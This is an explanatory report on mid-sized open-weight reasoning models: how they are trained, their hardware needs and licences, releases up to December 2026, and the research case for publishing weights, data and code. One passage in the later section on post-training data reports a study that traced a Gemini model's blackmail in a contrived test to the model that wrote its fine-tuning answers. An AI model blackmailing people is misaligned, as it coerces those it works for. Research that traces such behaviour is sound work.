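# Releasing Mid-Sized Reasoning Models with Open Weights as a Basis for Research

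## What a mid-sized open-weight reasoning model is

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained weights anyone can download and run. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and they determine what it outputs. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers, which helps a great deal with mathematics, programming and other tasks that take several steps. Since January 2025, companies including DeepSeek and Alibaba in China and OpenAI and Nvidia in the United States have published reasoning models small enough for a university group to run, examine and retrain on its own machines.

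Researchers and policymakers disagree about how much of such a model a developer should publish, and when. Some want developers to publish the weights. Others also want the training data and code, arguing that researchers can't study enough of the science with the weights alone. A third group wants developers to publish only after safety testing and otherwise to offer controlled access, in which approved researchers study or retrain a model on the developer's or a host's machines without holding the weights. Much of the dispute is over marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models, the internet and other tools already allow. These arguments are hard to judge without some idea of how developers build these models and what it takes to run one.

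### From raw text to worked solutions

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes a sequence of tokens through a stack of layers, each of which combines its input with a large set of learned numbers, and produces a probability for every possible next token. The learned numbers are called parameters, and "weights" usually means the same thing. To write an answer, software runs the model once for each new token, picking the token according to the probabilities and adding it to the sequence before the next run.

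Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage. The parameters start out random. The developer feeds in text and, after each batch, adjusts every parameter slightly to raise the probability the model gives the token that actually came next. The larger of the two open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025, gpt-oss-120b, was trained on trillions of tokens. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the training run took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, equivalent to about three months on a thousand chips.

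The pretraining text affects a model's safety and its test scores. OpenAI filtered out harmful material, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Such filtering is one safeguard, meaning a measure intended to stop a model from giving harmful help. Training the model to refuse is another. Web text also tends to contain published test questions with their answers. Researchers call this contamination, and a contaminated model can score well on a test because it saw the questions in training.

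Many developers then add a mid-training stage, which uses a smaller, more carefully chosen body of text weighted towards mathematics, code and long documents. The result is the base model, which continues text fluently but has no particular tendency to follow instructions or reason at length. The name is a little misleading, because developers often publish the base model only after mid-training, when it may already have been trained on many worked solutions.

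Training after the base model is called post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on problems paired with full written solutions. As in pretraining, each step raises the probability of the next token, but the text now consists of examples of the behaviour the developer wants. Reinforcement learning follows. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) describes this order for both gpt-oss models, with a large amount of compute used for the reinforcement learning stage.

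The kind of reinforcement learning that made reasoning models what they are is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The model attempts a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or a piece of code with unit tests, and the program gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In a popular version that DeepSeek introduced in 2024, the model makes a group of *G* attempts at the same problem, and the training software scores each attempt against the rest of its group:

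$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here *r* is the reward and *A* is the "advantage". Training makes every token in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the model gets two of eight attempts right. The average reward is 0.25. The two correct attempts each receive an advantage of about +1.7, and the six wrong ones each receive about −0.6. If all eight attempts are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. RLVR therefore needs problems that the model can already solve some of the time.

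It also needs problems that a program can grade, though developers have begun to work around this requirement. *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026) reports training on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks, many of which added a grading agent that judged the model's approach as well as whether its code passed.

RLVR tends to produce long chains of thought, the steps a model writes out, and longer chains generally lead to better answers. gpt-oss has three settings for how much it writes. On the 2024 problems of the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, OpenAI measured gpt-oss-120b at 56.3% on the low setting, 80.4% on medium and 95.8% on high, all with the same weights. Longer chains also take more computation. The smaller gpt-oss-20b used more than 20,000 tokens per AIME problem on average.

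Distillation is a cheaper way to get a reasoning model. It means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. A developer collects worked solutions from the stronger model and fine-tunes the weaker one on them, without needing to run reinforcement learning itself. Even well-funded companies now commonly use distillation. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that Thinking Machines used data generated by other open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, in the final phase of training its first model.

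Throughout all these stages the developer saves checkpoints, copies of the weights at one moment in training. The public usually gets only the last.

### Size, memory and hardware

In this report, a "mid-sized" model has roughly 10 to 120 billion total parameters. The term has no standard definition, and this report uses that range because such models run on one graphics processor (GPU) or one server.

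The reason is memory, since a model's weights have to sit in fast memory for it to run at a useful speed. The space they take is the number of parameters times the bits used for each. At 16 bits, or 2 bytes, 32 billion parameters need about 64 GB, which requires a data-centre GPU with 80 GB. Developers and users can reduce this by quantization, which means storing each weight less precisely. At 4 bits, the same model needs about 16 GB and can fit on a good gaming card.

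Real files are somewhat larger than the number of weights multiplied by the bits per weight. ModemGuides, in *Best Open-Source LLMs of April 2026 + Hardware Needed* (2026), puts Google's Gemma 4 31B at about 20 GB in a 4-bit version, where multiplication gives 15.5 GB. Part of the excess comes from scaling factors. In the 4-bit format that OpenAI chose for gpt-oss, each block of 32 weights shares an 8-bit scaling factor, which raises the average to 4.25 bits per weight. Some weights also stay at higher precision. By the figures in OpenAI's card, 114.7 billion of gpt-oss-120b's weights take about 61 GB at 4.25 bits each, and the remaining 2.1 billion add about 4 GB if they stay at 16 bits. The total of 65 GB matches the published file size of 60.8 GiB (a GiB is about 7% larger than a GB). At 16 bits throughout, the model would have taken 234 GB and needed three or more GPUs.

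A model needs working memory in addition to its weights. As it writes, it stores intermediate results for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them, and a reasoning model produces a lot of tokens. The design of gpt-oss-120b keeps this memory use low. The dimensions in its model card imply roughly 5 GB for a single conversation at the maximum length of 131,072 tokens, which still fits beside the weights on an 80 GB GPU. Serving many users at once multiplies the working memory required.

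Retraining every weight usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter to store the weight in two precisions, its latest gradient and two running averages. A 32-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 512 GB before it has processed any text, which is most of the memory on a server with eight 80 GB GPUs. Researchers with less hardware train a small set of added weights and leave the rest fixed. Both methods can run on one machine, which is much of the reason this size range appeals to academic groups.

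Most recent models have two parameter counts, the total and the number active for any one token. A dense model uses every parameter to produce every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many parallel blocks called experts, and a small component called the router selects which ones to use. Each layer of gpt-oss-120b has 128 experts. The router scores them all for every token, the four with the highest scores process it, and the layer adds their outputs, weighted by score. The model has 116.8 billion parameters in total, which OpenAI rounds to 117 billion, but only 5.1 billion, a little over 4%, are active for any one token.

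The number of active parameters determines the amount of arithmetic per token, and therefore largely determines speed and running cost. The total number of parameters determines how much memory the model needs, because the next token may need any expert. Gemma 4 31B is dense, so it does about six times as much arithmetic per token as gpt-oss-120b, though it takes up less than a third of the space. Which model counts as smaller depends on whether a laboratory is short of memory or time.

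A model's name can also lead readers to underestimate how much memory it needs. The name Qwen4-35B-A3B indicates 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active. But Qwen, Alibaba's model team, lists 57 billion on the model's page on Hugging Face, the site that hosts most open weights. TrustList, in *Qwen4-35B-A3B*, attributes the difference to about 20 billion parameters in a lookup table for short runs of tokens and 2 billion in a component that predicts several tokens at once.

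### What developers publish, and on what terms

At the closed end, a developer keeps the weights private and sells access through an API, which lets a customer's software send text to the developer's servers and get text back. Claude and GPT models work this way, as does Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's 2.4-trillion-parameter flagship. Stan (2026) noted in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* that the company had published the weights of earlier flagships. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model on the company's machines, as Thinking Machines Lab did with Inkling 2 Small while its weights were still closed.

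When a developer publishes a model's weights, users get the model itself. They can inspect its internal computations, retrain it or remove parts of it, and the developer can neither see nor stop this. OpenAI acknowledged in its model card that determined attackers could retrain the model to bypass its refusals, and that the company would be unable to revoke access. Such retraining, whether by attackers or by testers imitating them, is called adversarial fine-tuning.

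A fully open model also comes with its training data and training code, and usually its intermediate checkpoints, so that others can in principle trace how a behaviour arose. In *Open Language Models* (2026), Nathan Lambert reserves the term "open source" for such releases. He helped build one, the Olmo family from the American non-profit Ai2, so he has a stake in the distinction, but it is sound, and news coverage constantly blurs it. Many releases fall in between. Lambert's example is Nvidia's Nemotron family, which comes with a good part of its training data but not all of it. The Open Source Initiative maintains the standard definition of "open source", which Mozilla reads as requiring an account of the training data. When Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), it found none that met this requirement.

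Weights also come with a licence. The permissive ones are borrowed from ordinary software and let anyone use, modify, sell and redistribute the model so long as they keep the notice. DeepSeek uses the MIT licence, which is a few paragraphs long. Qwen, gpt-oss and Gemma 4 use Apache 2.0, which adds an explicit grant of patent rights. (OpenAI attaches a short usage policy to gpt-oss besides.)

Custom licences add conditions, which Lambert sorts by type. Revenue gates require a business to get a separate agreement once its revenue passes a threshold. For Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark Open, the threshold is $20 million and applies to companies that sell access to the model. Use restrictions, such as those in Meta's Llama licences, forbid listed purposes. The terms of Google's first three Gemma generations also reserved a right to restrict use remotely, which Google gave up when it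 moved Gemma 4 to Apache 2.0. Courts have tested very few of these conditions. They seldom affect research on mid-sized models, since the best-known ones now have permissive licences.

### Releases from 2025 to December 2026

DeepSeek-R1, published in January 2025, started the current line of work. The full model has 671 billion parameters, far too many for most university groups, but DeepSeek also released six distilled models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It made them by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on some 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning traces from R1. In March, Alibaba released QwQ-32B, which got its reasoning ability from reinforcement learning applied to the 32-billion-parameter model itself. In April, it released the Qwen3 family, which includes dense and mixture-of-experts models in many sizes.

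OpenAI released its gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI said the larger one performed close to the level of o4-mini on core reasoning tests. o4-mini is a closed reasoning model that OpenAI had launched that April. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, quoted by Willison (2025), called the larger gpt-oss model the most intelligent model that could run on a single H100 GPU, though it scored below larger open models from DeepSeek and Alibaba.

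Fully open releases came that autumn. In September a Swiss public consortium released Apertus, in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters, along with its data and code. The consortium had trained it on public supercomputers. Ai2's Olmo 3 followed in November, and its largest version has 32 billion parameters. Lambert lists Olmo 3 as the reasoning model among the fully open releases that matter most for research.

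Releases came faster in 2026. In April, Google released Gemma 4 as a dense model with 31 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion. In June it added a 12-billion-parameter version, which Lacombe and Martins (2026) presented in *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* as a model for laptops. Google DeepMind was still building on Gemma 4 in December, when it used the model as the basis for a predictor of how cells respond to drugs (Razzaq, *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response*, 2026). Alibaba released Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in April, and by October its mid-sized dense model was Qwen3.8 27B, which Ganglani (2026) recommended in *Qwen 4 27B?* for running at home.

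Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, released on 15 October 2026, is at the top of the mid-sized range. It has 120 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active. gen-ai.news' *NVIDIA Releases Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, a 120B Open Multimodal Agent Model* (2026) notes that a 4-bit version runs on a single DGX Spark, a desktop machine. The successor, Nemotron 4 Super, is due in early 2027, according to Hintze's *KI-Agenten auf Speed*.

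Despite its name, Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines Lab launched on 5 November, is too large to count as mid-sized. It has 594 billion parameters, about five times the upper limit of the range, and its weights would take up some 300 GB even at 4 bits. The way it was released is more interesting. The company first offered it to customers with closed weights and planned to publish the weights under Apache 2.0 a week later, once outside safety testers had finished.

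The newest mid-sized release is Qwen4-35B-A3B, whose weights Alibaba published under Apache 2.0 in early December. It takes text, images and video, and TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reports that users can adjust its reasoning effort or switch reasoning off. Less than three weeks earlier, Alibaba had kept its flagship, Qwen4-Max, closed, so the mid-sized model is so far the only one of the two that outsiders can study rather than just query.

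### How far behind the frontier

The largest open models are now about three months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag using an Artificial Analysis index that scores models from different years on one scale. For each open model, he found when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, against 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score as Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days earlier. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag has varied without a clear trend: DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind on its release, and Kimi K3 was 95. Raschka acknowledges that the method understates the distance to whatever closed labs have built but not released.

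These are flagship models, however, and Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters. Mozilla's September 2026 comparison by hardware, which also uses Artificial Analysis scores, is better evidence for mid-sized models. The best model that ran on one server scored ten points below the top, and the best that ran on one GPU scored twenty-three points below. Mozilla does not make clear whether "the top" is the best closed model or the best open one, but it puts those two only three points apart. The one-GPU figure applies to most mid-sized models. The one-server figure probably reflects a much larger model, since a server with eight 80 GB GPUs can hold a trillion parameters at 4 bits.

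Twenty-three points is a large gap. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) reports that the best open model a 128 GB laptop could run scored 10 on an Artificial Analysis index in May 2024 and 47 in May 2026. At that pace, models on small hardware would need about fifteen months to gain twenty-three points. The estimate is crude, because the index changes between versions and progress is not steady, but it suggests that a researcher with one GPU is working a year or more behind the frontier rather than three months.

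The shortfall also depends heavily on the task. The two gpt-oss models are a good example because OpenAI trained them in much the same way, but one is nearly six times the size of the other. On the high reasoning setting without tools, OpenAI reported that the larger model scored 92.5% on the 2025 AIME and the smaller 91.7%. The gap was wider on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that require knowledge as well as reasoning, where the larger model scored 80.1% and the smaller 71.5%. OpenAI attributed the smaller model's weakness on such tasks to its size. A mid-sized model can therefore be excellent for studying how a model works through a competition problem but a much poorer guide to what frontier models know.

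## The case for publishing the weights

Nathan Lambert argues for open models mainly as a researcher who needs them. In August 2025 he launched the ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models), a campaign for American laboratories to train and publish leading models. *Towards American Truly Open Models*, the project's founding text on Interconnects, describes open weights and data as "the core currency of recent AI research". He argued that closed laboratories put most of their resources into their next model, while outside researchers can pursue ideas that may take two, five or ten years to pay off, provided they have good models to work on.

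The research argument that he and others make comes down to four premises:

1. Some research needs the weights themselves, and an ordinary API is no substitute.
2. Few research groups can train a capable model of their own.
3. Mid-sized models are cheap enough for universities to run and capable enough to be worth studying.
4. One release can serve any number of groups.

If all four are true, a developer that publishes a mid-sized model makes possible a good deal of research that would not otherwise happen, though this conclusion covers only the benefits. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) describe the benefits of open weights at some length but add that these don't settle whether a developer should release any particular model. Their caution is notable because some of them work for Z.AI, the Chinese company that publishes the GLM models.

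### What researchers can do with the weights

The most obvious use is further training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists fine-tuning through an API as a separate level of access, between ordinary API use and downloadable weights. Typically the customer supplies examples and the company runs its own training procedure on them. That is fine for adapting a model to a task, but someone studying RLVR usually wants to change the procedure itself. They might replace the formula for the advantage or reward something other than a correct answer, then save a checkpoint every few steps to see when the model's behaviour changed.

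Weights also let researchers read and edit activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes to produce its next token. In gpt-oss-120b, each of the 36 layers passes on 2,880 of these numbers for every token. A researcher can record them while the model processes true statements and again while it processes false ones, and look for a consistent difference. Such a difference only establishes a correlation, so the researcher can then add it to the activations during a new run, or subtract it, and see whether the answer changes. Researchers can't run this experiment through an API that returns only text.

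Then there are the output probabilities. A user of an API mostly sees only the tokens the model picked. With the weights, a researcher can calculate the probability of any answer *y* to a prompt *x*, including answers the model hardly ever gives, by adding up the logarithms for its tokens:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Someone with a model's weights can compute the exact probability of a given answer in a single pass, whereas someone who can only sample from the model has to estimate it from repeated attempts. If an answer has ten tokens and the model gives each a probability of one half, the whole answer has a probability of 1 in 1,024, so it would take about a thousand attempts to see it once. Some APIs do return probabilities, but according to *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026), this is far from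 universal, and providers' methods of calculating them are neither transparent nor deterministic.

Finally, a downloaded copy never changes. Companies update and retire the models behind their APIs, which is one of several reasons closed models are a weak basis for scientific inference.

*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, sorts more than 250 publications that used model weights by what the researchers did with them, and compares these with more than 130 publications that used closed models. It identifies eight broad uses, of which five were possible only with weights, two mostly needed them and one did not. Besides further training, the uses that need weights include compressing models, combining several into one and measuring how they perform on different hardware,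 according to CSET's summary. The study is good evidence that weights widen the range of possible research, but it doesn't show what share of AI research needs them, because the 250 publications were chosen for having used weights.

Advocates also tend to conflate needing access to a model's internals with needing a copy of its weights. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) presents software and a shared service that let researchers run experiments on the activations of large open models hosted elsewhere. A company could in principle offer a similar service for a closed model, and supporters of controlled access rely on this point.

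### What it costs to build on a released model

The best-known example of cheap research on a mid-sized model is s1. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters, and turned it into a reasoning model. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and had Google's Gemini write out a solution to each. They then cut the set to 1,000 questions. To do this they removed badly formatted items and anything that either of two Qwen models could already solve, and spread the rest over 50 subject areas. Fine-tuning on those 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100 GPUs:

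$$16 \text{ GPUs} \times \frac{26}{60} \text{ hours} \approx 6.9 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

That costs about $14 at $2 per GPU-hour. The model went from 8 correct answers to 15 on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. It reached 17 when the team also stopped it from finishing too early by suppressing the token that ends its reasoning and inserting the word "Wait".

Ai2's Olmo 3 is a good guide to what pretraining a model of this size costs, because its larger version also has 32 billion parameters and Ai2 has published unusually full accounts of its work. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) puts the pretraining run at about 1.05 million GPU-hours, some 150,000 times the s1 figure. At the same price per GPU-hour, that would cost $2.1 million. On a single server with eight H100s, the s1 run would take about an hour and the pretraining run about fifteen years. Alibaba's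 costs were probably higher, because *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports using only about a sixth as many training tokens as Qwen3 32B.

Both figures leave out the work that led up to the final run. Morrison and colleagues found that experiments, failed runs and other development took up 82% of the 8.34 million GPU-hours behind the Olmo 3 family. At $2 an hour, the full total would have cost nearly $17 million. The s1 team used 394 GPU-hours on a comparison model trained on all 59,000 examples, which did about as well as the one trained on 1,000. The project therefore used at least 400 GPU-hours. A university department could still afford that, along with whatever the team paid for Gemini's solutions and for a Claude model to grade answers.

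Reasoning ability costs more than $14 to produce. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that pretraining had already exposed the Qwen model to a great deal of reasoning and that their examples merely activated this ability. If so, they were using computation that Alibaba had paid for, which is the saving that advocates of open weights have in mind.

Reinforcement learning takes far more compute than this kind of fine-tuning. After supervised fine-tuning, the reasoning version of Olmo 3 32B needed another 97,000 GPU-hours, almost all of them for RLVR. The model had to generate huge numbers of attempts averaging more than 10,000 tokens each. An eight-GPU server would take about 500 days to do this. Few universities could repeat it, so the quality of the model they start with matters a great deal.

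Nvidia announced four reasoning models designed for this purpose on 18 July 2025, with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters (*OpenReasoning-Nemotron*, 2025). It made them by generating five million solutions with DeepSeek's updated R1 and fine-tuning Qwen2.5 models on the results. DeepSeek had distilled the update into only one model, with 8 billion parameters, and Nvidia wanted to give researchers with different amounts of hardware more choice. It applied no reinforcement learning, so that others could study what their own methods added to an already strong model. By Nvidia's figures, the largest model scored 89.2% on the 2024 AIME, far above s1. Nvidia has kept to this approach with *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter model from August 2026, whose full-precision weights it offers mainly as a starting point for customization.

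### Who can train a model and who can run one

Very few academic groups could pretrain a model like these. In *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), 62% of respondents had fewer than eight GPUs, and only 2.2% had a thousand or more. That survey is three years old, but more recent figures give the same impression. By the prices in *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), a machine with eight H100s cost $250,000 and could pretrain a model with one billion parameters in four days. CSET estimated that the National AI Research Resource pilot, a US government programme for academics, started with computing resources equal to about 5,000 H100s in total. Lambert thinks a laboratory needs more than 10,000 to produce leading open models. Ai2, a non-profit, and the public Swiss consortium behind Apertus have trained large models, but they are exceptions with very large budgets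 by academic standards.

Running an existing model is much easier, up to a certain size. *NNsight and NDIF* put that limit at around 70 billion parameters for laboratories with A100 or H100 GPUs, and described a sharp rise in cost and complexity beyond it. The paper also surveyed 184 papers on the internal workings of language models. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge on which guessing gets 25%. Much better open models were available, so publishing weights had not been enough by itself, and researchers also needed capable models at sizes they could handle. Mixture-of-experts designs and 4-bit weights have since raised the size limit.

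*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) attributes the long popularity of models with 32 and 70 billion parameters to the hardware that people commonly have. Whether mid-sized models are capable enough to be worth studying depends on the research question. They now do well enough at competition mathematics for research on how RLVR works, but they are a year or more behind the frontier overall. Whether findings from them hold for larger models is a separate and harder question, so the case for releasing them is weakest for research that aims to understand the most capable systems.

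One release can serve many groups because copying a file costs almost nothing. Both s1 and Nvidia's largest OpenReasoning model were built from the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. By Lambert and Brand's count, people had downloaded Qwen models 942 million times by March 2026, and Qwen was the basis of 69% of the new modified models on Hugging Face that February. However, automated systems inflate download counts, and about three quarters of the downloads in the data were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Still, at the top of the mid-sized range, gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super reached roughly 17 to 20 times the target that Lambert and Brand had set for models of their size.

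### The open letter of July 2026

In July 2026 the US government appeared to be considering restrictions on open weights. Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model not far behind the best American ones. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, describes talk in Washington of banning or limiting such models on national security grounds. On 21 July the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the possibility of sanctions on foreign developers that had distilled American models, and called such distillation theft. Fortune (2026) discussed the debate in terms of Chinese models, while Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, thought the government might restrict open weights in general over safety.

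Twenty-five companies and organizations replied on 24 July with an open letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Besides Nvidia, the first signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral, Hugging Face and Mozilla. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, shared the letter in his first post on X. According to *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI, Google and SpaceX were missing at first but signed over the following weekend. By 3 August, Microsoft's copy of the letter had more than 270 signatories, including Amazon and Lambert's Interconnects. Anthropic never signed, and explained its position separately.

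The signatories mentioned neither China nor any specific proposal. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, and to pay for shared datasets and evaluation tools. They defended distillation as a normal technique but accepted that governments should deal with unlawful copying from closed models. They conceded the main objection to their position, that a developer loses control of the weights on release and modified versions are hard to trace.

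Most of the companies' letter is about competition, lower prices and customers' control over their own systems. In the fairly small part about research, the companies wrote that universities could build on advanced models without training their own, and that many outside researchers could find and fix vulnerabilities.

### Which arguments apply to mid-sized models

In his October 2026 lecture at Harvard, Lambert distinguished between the motives for supporting open models. Some people have commercial reasons, some want to help science, and others fear concentrated power or object in principle to anyone controlling the technology. Lambert included himself in the group that cares about science. The distinction matters here because the arguments don't all apply equally to a model that runs on one GPU or one server.

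The commercial argument applies very well to mid-sized models. Businesses have plenty of routine work for which a frontier model is needlessly expensive, and the letter's signatories recommended efficient, specialized models for it. Some of the signatories also stand to gain. *Open-source AI without Jensen* (Lambert, 2026) explains that Nvidia supports open models partly to avoid depending on a few large customers, which might develop their own chips. That is a reason to check Nvidia's claims about the economy, but it doesn't affect whether OpenReasoning-Nemotron is useful to a doctoral student.

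Concern about concentrated power gives much less support to mid-sized releases, because publishing a much weaker model does little to stop a handful of companies from controlling the most capable systems. The letter's argument that defenders against cyberattacks need models comparable to those the attackers use also gives mid-sized releases little support. Mid-sized models do offer a more modest kind of independence. For example, hospitals can keep patient data on their own machines, and speakers of less common languages can adapt a model that its developer never optimized for them.

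The geopolitical argument concerns which country's developers publish the weights. Lambert and Brand found that Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025 and led by 1.15 billion to 723 million by March 2026. Small and mid-sized Qwen models account for much of that lead, so the American government would have good reason to support releases in this range if it wanted to regain the lead. For most experiments, though, the developer's nationality makes no difference. Researchers need someone to keep publishing good models, and at present they depend heavily on Alibaba. Lambert observed in the ATOM text that researchers had done most of their RLVR work on Qwen. He was arguing for American alternatives, but his observation also implies that a ban on Chinese weights would have hit American researchers in that field first.

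## The case for publishing data and code as well as weights

Nobody outside Alibaba knows exactly what text the Qwen models were trained on, so the many RLVR results on them are hard to interpret. If a short run of reinforcement learning makes a Qwen model much better at mathematics, the run may have taught it something new or brought out something it had already learned in pretraining. *K2-V2* (K2 Team, 2025) suggests that hidden differences in pretraining data may explain why published results on reinforcement learning vary so much. The paper describes a fully open model with 70 billion parameters, which the team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence trained on about 12 trillion tokens of text.

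Others who publish everything include Ai2, the Swiss institutions behind Apertus, and the Marin project at Stanford. Ettinger and colleagues object that the final weights alone leave out much of what people need to know to modify a model, because many changes belong early in training. The K2 Team points out, for example, that further training on a new subject can erode a model's other abilities, and that a common remedy is to mix some of the original training text back in. Anyone without that text has to guess at a substitute. In *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) want developers to publish their values too, and they released the charter that guided part of their own post-training.

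The K2 Team concedes that openness isn't enough by itself. Training a weak base model to reason yields little scientific insight, however well its makers documented it.

### What the Olmo 3 release contains

Heineman (2026), an Ai2 researcher, says a fully open release needs detailed recipes and documentation as well as data, code and checkpoints. Olmo 3 includes all of these for both its 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter models.

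Olmo 3's pretraining data, Dolma 3 Mix, holds about 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other text. Ai2 trained the 7B model on all of it but stopped the 32B model at 5.5 trillion. Mid-training added 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and Ai2 deliberately included worked solutions, or thinking traces. A last stage used long documents so that the models could handle longer texts. For each stage, Ettinger and colleagues released the text they used and the larger pool they selected it from, along with checkpoints, training logs and the code for cleaning the data.

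Post-training then splits into three branches. The Think models went through supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning (training on pairs of better and worse answers) and RLVR. The Instruct models answer without written reasoning. The RL-Zero models, which exist only at 7B, skipped the first two steps and were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Ai2 made separate RL-Zero versions for mathematics, code, instruction following and a general mix, and removed training problems that overlapped with the earlier data. Researchers can use these models to compare reinforcement learning methods without the suspicion of contamination that affects similar results on Qwen.

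Lambert explained that much of Olmo 3's post-training data came from other companies' models, and that in the preference pairs for the Think models, Qwen3 32B wrote the better answer and Qwen3 0.6B the worse one. Outsiders can read every example but can't find out why Qwen answered as it did. This matters because models can pick up odd behaviour from the models that wrote their training data. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, compared the post-training of Google's Gemini with Olmo's. They traced two Gemini behaviours, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test, largely to the model that wrote the fine-tuning answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed the behaviours when deleting the prompts did not.

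### Tracing an answer to training text

Ai2's OlmoTrace searches the training data for word-for-word matches with a model's answer and shows the documents that contain them. Ai2 notes that it can work with any model if the user has the training data. Willison quotes Ai2's description of OlmoTrace running in real time on Olmo 3 Think 32B. A match shows that the passage was in the training data, but not that it caused the answer, since a common phrase may appear in thousands of documents and a model can learn an idea from text that words it differently.

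Statistical attribution estimates how training documents influence a model, rather than matching words. In one common approach, a document counts as influential if training on it would adjust the weights in much the same direction as training on the correct answer to a test question. Riedl (2026) applied a method based on such adjustments to Olmo 3 7B in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*. Scores for single documents were too noisy to use, so Riedl pooled them into 576 categories, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats. The influential parts of the data were clearly different for questions about everyday social situations and questions about science, and the difference was sharper for tests of reasoning than for tests of knowledge.

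The study then made the model unlearn selected documents. Removing the influence of high-scoring topics such as literature lowered the social reasoning score more than removing random documents from the same topic did. Riedl treats this as only partial evidence of cause, which seems right, but nobody could attempt the experiment on a model with secret data. According to Ai2, such work had until then mostly happened inside large laboratories. In September 2026, Ai2 reported that Goodfire, an interpretability company, had since used Ai2's post-training data to trace unwanted behaviour to individual examples and test targeted fixes.

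### Where "wait" comes from

Reasoning models often write "wait" before going back over a step. The s1 team inserted the word to keep its model reasoning. DeepSeek had found that such words became several times more frequent during the reinforcement learning of R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, and many readers concluded that reinforcement learning had taught the model to reconsider. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) investigated where the word comes from in *Inherited, Not Invented*.

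Researchers had 120 models and checkpoints answer competition math problems from MATH-500 and counted how often "wait" appeared per 1,000 tokens. In Olmo 3 7B, the rate was 0.04 after pretraining, 4.03 after mid-training and 4.94 in the finished base model. The mathematics version of RL-Zero then raised it to about 12.7. Reinforcement learning had amplified a behavior that the model acquired in mid-training, when Ai2 added thinking traces. In the Think model, which had already been fine-tuned, reinforcement learning raised the rate only from 3.9 to 4.5.

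The study also covered 18 models whose developers had applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model that hardly ever wrote "wait". Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but 17 of the 18 still almost never wrote the word. One of them, built on Qwen2.5-32B, rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, though its starting score was low partly because of the prompt format. It wrote "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens. By contrast, 13 of 14 models began writing the word after fine-tuning on reasoning traces.

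The exception among the 18 started from Qwen3-4B-Base. Kou and colleagues suspect that this base model had a latent tendency to write the word, because Alibaba describes a pretraining stage with extra reasoning and synthetic data. They couldn't confirm or rule this out, because it is unclear from Alibaba's account whether that data included reasoning traces.

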